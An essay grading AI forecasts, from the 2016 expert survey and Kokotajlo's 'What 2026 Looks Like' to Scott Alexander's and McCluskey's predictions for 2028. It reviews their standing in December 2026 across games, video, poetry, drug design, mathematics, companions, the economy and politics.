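The 2016 expert survey is a better test of whether people in general underestimated AI than one paragraph by one author. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller, and each respondent saw only a few. Some gave the year by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and others gave the probability that it would be reached within 10, 20 or 50 years.

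In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander found that the experts' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. The only outcome outside their 90% range was that AI had still not beaten the best humans at the mobile game Angry Birds. He concluded that the experts' forecasts were neither too early nor too late overall.

A separate grading, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI*, supports the same conclusion. It gives the experts a Brier score of about 0.21, modestly better than always answering 50%. To test whether the experts were biased, the grader lengthened or shortened all their predicted waiting times by a factor of 1.5. The score worsened to about 0.26 with longer waits and 0.29 with shorter ones. Some verdicts were debatable. The grader marked the milestone of writing a high school essay that would get high marks as not yet achieved,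 because the grader had found no public case of one written entirely by ChatGPT. This surprised a reader, since schoolwork was such an obvious use for ChatGPT.

But the balance comes from errors in opposite directions. The experts' median dates were 2024 for simple Python programs and 2026 for high-school essays, and language models could do both, or very nearly, by the end of 2022. Progress in games and robotics was slower than the experts expected. They had predicted a robot that folds laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, and nobody had built one by the grading date. Their median date for driving a truck was 2027, much later than McCluskey's forecast implied. The survey therefore supports both sides of the dispute, depending on whether one looks at language tasks or at games and robotics.

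The experts' earlier success may also have been luck, as one commenter on the grading argued. When Grace's team repeated the survey in mid-2022, the new respondents still placed several milestones about five years away. ChatGPT reached some of them within months, and AI had clearly reached at least one before the survey came out. The surveyed researchers seem to have been surprised too. Their median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then jumped to 2047 in the next survey, in late 2023.

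Forecasts with precise scores show the same surprise more clearly. In August 2021, forecasters recruited for the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it solved 50%. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on making image recognition hard to fool. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. "Superforecasters", people with outstanding records of forecasting other subjects such as elections and wars, gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters' skill evidently did not carry over to AI, where they did worse than the experts.

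Deadlines make it harder to judge whether forecasters underestimated AI progress, because a forecaster can expect too much of the next year and still be right about where AI is heading. The State of AI Report, an annual review, gives its predictions twelve months to come true. It has made 78 public predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them. Its authors do the grading themselves, and they list predicting things too early among their typical failures. They had to mark some predictions as misses that later came true.

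At least one person did forecast language models in detail. In 2021 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", an imagined year-by-year history of AI. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) breaks the years 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and finds 19 totally correct. By its yearly figures, nine others were ambiguous or partly correct and seven were wrong. Accuracy fell for later years, from seven of nine totally correct for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. Kokotajlo wrote three years after Alexander, when GPT-3 had already shown what more computing power could do. People also remember his forecast partly because it turned out well.

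Alexander was still impressed by Kokotajlo's predictions. In a 2025 essay read aloud on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast, he wrote "He got it all right", then listed exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the US to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to master Diplomacy in 2025, but Cicero was already playing it well in 2022.

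## The predictions for 2028 and how they stand in December 2026

Alexander ended the grading post with a new list of predictions for 2028 that corrects some faults of the first list. This time he gave probabilities for predictions about AI's creative work, including cartoons, films, poetry and philosophy papers, and about chatbots that people treat as romantic partners. He also wrote longer definitions, such as how many Americans must talk to a romantic chatbot and how often. McCluskey copied the predictions into Bayesian Investor and added his own probabilities underneath. McCluskey's copy contains no predictions about self-driving vehicles, which dominated the AI predictions of 2018.

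Most of the probabilities are low. In a passage of the grading post preserved in Scene Wiki, Alexander expected AI to keep improving as companies trained larger models, but found this "less obvious" than it had been for the past five years. He wrote that GPT-4 might use up the available training text and would cost about $100 million to train. If costs rose another hundredfold, he thought, even the largest companies would be risking their future on a single model.

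The deadline for the predictions is more than a year away. In the table, "met" means the evidence already satisfies the prediction as worded, and "open" means neither outcome is clearly more likely.

| Prediction for 2028 | Alexander | McCluskey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches mediocre human level at any computer game, with unlimited practice | 25% | 35% | Likely |
| AI learns a new game about as fast as a person | 10% | 30% | Open |
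| AI makes a short cartoon to order | 40% | 75% | Met |
| AI makes a film as good as big-budget ones | 2% | 6% | Unlikely |
| AI writes a philosophy paper good enough for a journal | 65% | 70% | Likely |
| AI writes poetry Alexander can't tell from his favorite poets' | 70% | 80% | Likely |
| AI drug design notably raises the number of drug applications | 20% | 15% | Unlikely |
| Something else at least as exciting happens in science | 30% | 30% | Met |
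| 350,000 Americans have an AI romantic companion | 33% | 40% | Met |
| AI visibly and directly moves a big macroeconomic indicator | 15% | 12% or 20% | Open |
| AI is a bigger political issue than abortion | 20% | 55% | Open |
| Gary Marcus can still find three ordinary situations that trip up the best language models | 30% | 25% | Open |

### Computer games

For the first game prediction to come true, an off-the-shelf AI must reach the level of a mediocre human at a random computer game after unlimited play against itself. Programmers may spend a few days connecting the AI to the game but may not redesign it. The second prediction doesn't allow unlimited practice. The AI must play a new game about as well as a first-time player and improve at about the same rate, though Alexander would accept learning ten times slower.

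AI models finished some long commercial games in 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026), which checks predictions for that year, reports that Claude Opus 4.7, a language model from Anthropic, completed Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps spread over months. In June a newer Anthropic model, Fable, completed Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which Planned Obsolescence estimates is not far from what a ten-year-old would need. But the models may have learned from the many Pokémon guides on the internet. In the newer card game Slay the Spire 2, AI agents with software customized for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 runs two levels up.

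Less familiar games make a better test. *Game2Player* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models and 15 first-time human players the same 287 tasks in 50 web games. The people got 69.4% of the way to their goals on average and completed 51.8% of the tasks. Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol made the most progress, at 62.7%, and Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most tasks, at 41.1%. The models had an advantage because the games paused while they thought, whereas the people had to play in real time.

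The same models performed closer to the level of beginners on GameWorld, another set of 34 browser games. The best model scored 69.2% for progress in Jiang and colleagues' tests. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) lists 64.1% for a novice human and 82.6% for an expert. The novice completed more tasks than any of the models, but each human score comes from a single person.

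AI has done best on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract, turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a September 2026 post by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*), so that share may have changed. By December, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with the second kind of harness, and Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard one with 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

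The higher scores are probably the right ones for Alexander's purpose. He allowed programmers to adapt the AI to a game's interface, and a harness that preserves reasoning is not specific to any game. People also remember their earlier reasoning as they play. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had already shown how much the harness matters. One setting kept the model's reasoning and the other condensed long histories. In one of the games, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's.

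Alexander also gave a 50% chance that a product like "AI plus an internal scratchpad" or "AI with stable memory" would fulfill its promise and be useful enough to release. McCluskey found the wording too vague to bet on. Companies now sell models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, so the prediction has come true on any ordinary reading.

People keep a clearer lead in games where the hard part is discovering the rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) contains 70 such games in seven tiers. Even counting only the best model for each game, the models scored 57 out of 70 overall and 9 out of 20 in the top two tiers. For each game, at least one person won on the first attempt, in some cases using pen and paper. Matching those people is a higher bar than Alexander's, because the one person who solves a hard puzzle may be far better than a mediocre player.

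None of these tests allows the unlimited practice in Alexander's first prediction. The closest is another experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which an AI agent wrote a program to play each game, watched the results and revised the code. With the stronger setup, these programs reliably completed 82 of 145 tasks across 20 games. They read the positions of visible objects directly from the game rather than from the screen image, which Alexander's "some kind of API" would probably allow. An AI that can write and improve its own game-playing programs has a good chance of reaching mediocre human level at most games by 2028. The second prediction is more doubtful, since models still trail first-time players slightly on unfamiliar web games and few tests measure how fast the models improve.

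McCluskey expected the wording to be a bigger obstacle than the technology. He gave the first prediction a 35% chance of being true, 25% of being false and 40% of being too hard to resolve. For the second, his figures were 30%, 25% and 45%. Excluding the unresolvable cases, that works out to a 58% chance of the first coming true and 55% for the second, far above Alexander's 25% and 10%.

The prediction is hard to grade because "arbitrary computer games" could mean typical browser games, or it could include shooters that demand quick reactions and strategy games that last a hundred hours. *AI GameStore* (2026) proposes the widest test, covering every game that people could imagine and enjoy, with human opponents who have had the same experience and time. Nobody can run that test in full, but a grader could settle the matter fairly by drawing a random sample of games from a large online store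 before seeing how any AI plays them.

### Films, philosophy and poetry

The cartoon prediction is the easiest to grade. Alexander asked for a short clip that "kind of resembles what you want", and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo could make one by 2025. McCluskey had given this a 75% chance and Alexander 40%, so McCluskey's forecast was much better.

An AI-made film equal to a big-budget production is still far off. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would turn a one-paragraph prompt into a reasonably coherent four-minute video with at least two characters. It gave a 20% chance to a film of more than ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry. Neither had clearly happened by mid-August, when the best examples the forecaster's AI assistants found were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. The forecaster thought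 the four-minute video was on track for the end of the year and would not have found the longer film very surprising either. A feature film has to stay coherent for about ten times as long as a ten-minute film, with good acting and images that look right on a cinema screen. AI is still unlikely to produce one by 2028, though Alexander's 2% now looks too low.

Alexander required only that everyone agree the philosophy paper was good enough, not that a journal accept it. Requiring acceptance would have been impractical, because journals generally refuse AI as an author and would reject an honest submission whatever its quality. But his test has a practical problem too, since philosophers seldom all agree about a paper.

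The best argument against the prediction is that AI writes worse than it reasons. By August 2026 AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but Planned Obsolescence reported that, according to several people, the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the papers alone. That weakness matters more in philosophy, where most of a paper is explanation. But Alexander did not ask for a leading journal, and less selective ones publish plenty of modest papers, so the prediction will probably come true.

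For poetry, Alexander is the judge, and his favorites are Byron, Pope and Tennyson. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published an experiment in which ordinary readers tried to tell poems by ten well-known poets, including Byron, from imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Alexander knows these poets far better than those readers did and may recognize their genuine poems, but a blind test of obscure verses could settle the question. He would probably fail it, because models have improved so much since the experiment.

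### Drugs and discoveries

A company can use AI to find a promising drug molecule in months, but it then needs years of human trials before it can ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve the drug. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published encouraging results from a 71-patient trial of a lung drug it had developed with AI, but a single drug falls far short of a notable rise in applications.

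Alexander's wording could include companies' applications to the FDA for permission to begin human trials, which could rise much sooner, and he would also accept a rise that "seems about to be" happening. McCluskey gave 15% to a rise caused by better drug design but 30% to any rise caused by AI, because he thought AI was more likely to help companies deal with the FDA than to design great drugs. Alexander's prediction requires better design, so it will probably fail.

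The companion prediction, that something else at least as exciting would happen in scientific research, came true in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. OpenAI produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move under an outside force. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's organizers cited both as signs that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had earlier solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem in graph theory, the study of networks.

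These results came faster than Alexander expected even in early 2025, two years after he made the list. He was discussing a bet between Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and one question in the bet was whether AI would make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. In a passage preserved by Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki, he guessed that most people would put such a discovery in 2026 at about the 95th percentile of fast timelines. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but few problems in any science were as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

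Alexander's standard was only a rise in drug applications, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least that exciting. A strict grader could still object that mathematics is not scientific research. That would make the verdict less certain, because the State of AI Report found no broad agreement on the importance of the discoveries reported from several AI science systems.

### Companions, the economy and politics

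The prediction about romantic companions requires 350,000 Americans, about one in a thousand, to talk at least weekly to an AI that they consider a kind of romantic partner. In a 2025 survey by Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, 19% of US adults, or about 50 million people, said they had chatted with an AI designed to simulate a romantic partner. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI Companion Piece* that people mostly do not use AI companions for romance or erotica, but the prediction is true if even one in a hundred of those 50 million does so every week.

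Alexander gave a 15% chance to a visible bump or dip in "some big macroeconomic indicator", such as GDP, unemployment or inflation, as a direct effect of AI. The best evidence for such an effect is investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that spending on computing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up only about 4% of the economy. But the US imports much of that equipment, and imports do not add to GDP. Companies would also have spent some of the money on other projects if they had not spent it on AI.

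There is less sign that AI has affected employment. As in 2023, national unemployment figures show no jump that economists agree AI caused. Erik Brynjolfsson and two Stanford colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen behind that of other workers. They first estimated the gap at 13%, in August 2025, and it has widened since. Other economists see little effect on the labor market as a whole. Alexander's prediction was about national unemployment, so the gap counts toward it only if it grows large enough to move the national rate.

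The prediction may already be true if a boom in building data centers counts as a "direct effect" of AI, but not if AI has to change output or prices by doing work. McCluskey saw this difficulty in 2023 and gave the prediction a 12% chance on a strict reading with only Alexander's three indicators, and 20% if a rise in expected interest rates could also count.

The two men disagreed most about politics. Alexander gave a 60% chance that AI would be a smaller political issue than abortion in 2028, and McCluskey gave 20%. Abortion still brings people to the polls, and voters in ten states decided ballot measures on it in November 2024. State legislators introduced more than a thousand bills on AI in 2025, and investors and technology executives started a political fund with over $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. The trend favors McCluskey, but Alexander didn't say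 whether he would measure an issue's size by votes, spending, laws or attention.

### The Gary Marcus question

Alexander had been arguing with Marcus about language models' mistakes since 2022. He had given a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used to test GPT-3. The child got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. He had noticed that newer models soon stopped making most of the mistakes Marcus listed. In the 2028 list he gave a 30% chance that Marcus could still find three "semi-normal" situations in which the most advanced language models made ridiculous errors more than half the time. The errors had to be ones a human teenager wouldn't make.

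Alexander also opened a play-money prediction market, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to …*. Traders put the chance at 43% in a copy from October 2025. The market's terms differ slightly from those in the list. Someone else may take Marcus's place, and a leading chatbot has to fail only half the time, not more than half. Both versions exclude tricks like "SolidGoldMagikarp", a string of characters that made older models behave strangely because of how those models split up text.

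Traders have argued about what a teenager can do. Marcus claimed in 2025 that a bright and patient seven-year-old could solve the eight-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that takes at least 255 moves. One trader tried it and made no mistakes but found it tedious, and pointed out that a teenager who could do it might not be willing to. The market's criterion is what a teenager "could certainly answer", while the list's is errors that a teenager "wouldn't make". A bored teenager makes many errors, so the same puzzle could count in the market but not in the list.

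Another trader complained that models invented new pieces during chess games, and a third replied that they had done the same as a teenager playing blindfold. Several asked Alexander to define a "bizarre" trick, and one was almost certain he would decide by how people were "vibing" at the time.

Marcus can try as many questions as he likes and needs only three that work. But the best models must fail them repeatedly, and models have improved a great deal since traders set that price. McCluskey's 25% now looks more reasonable than the market's 43%.

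### Which way the errors lean

Alexander gave less than 50% to all three predictions in the table that have already come true, and his average squared error on them is 0.43. McCluskey's is 0.30, mainly because he was more confident about cartoons. Both men's final scores may be better than these. A prediction that something will happen by 2028 can come true early but can't fail until the deadline, so early scores include only the predictions that came true.

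A fairer test is to compare the total number of events with the number Alexander expected. Leaving out the Marcus question, where a "yes" would mean slower progress, his probabilities for the other eleven predictions add up to about 3.3. Three have happened, and three more are likely. McCluskey's add up to about 4.5. Both men seem to have underestimated progress in AI, Alexander more than McCluskey. In 2018 both had overestimated progress in self-driving vehicles.

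The total could still end close to Alexander's if the game, philosophy and poetry predictions all fail or cannot be graded. Faster progress could also push it well beyond six, because the second game prediction and the predictions about the economy and politics are still open. The Marcus question will stay open longest, because it depends on what 2028's best models get wrong, and those models do not exist yet.
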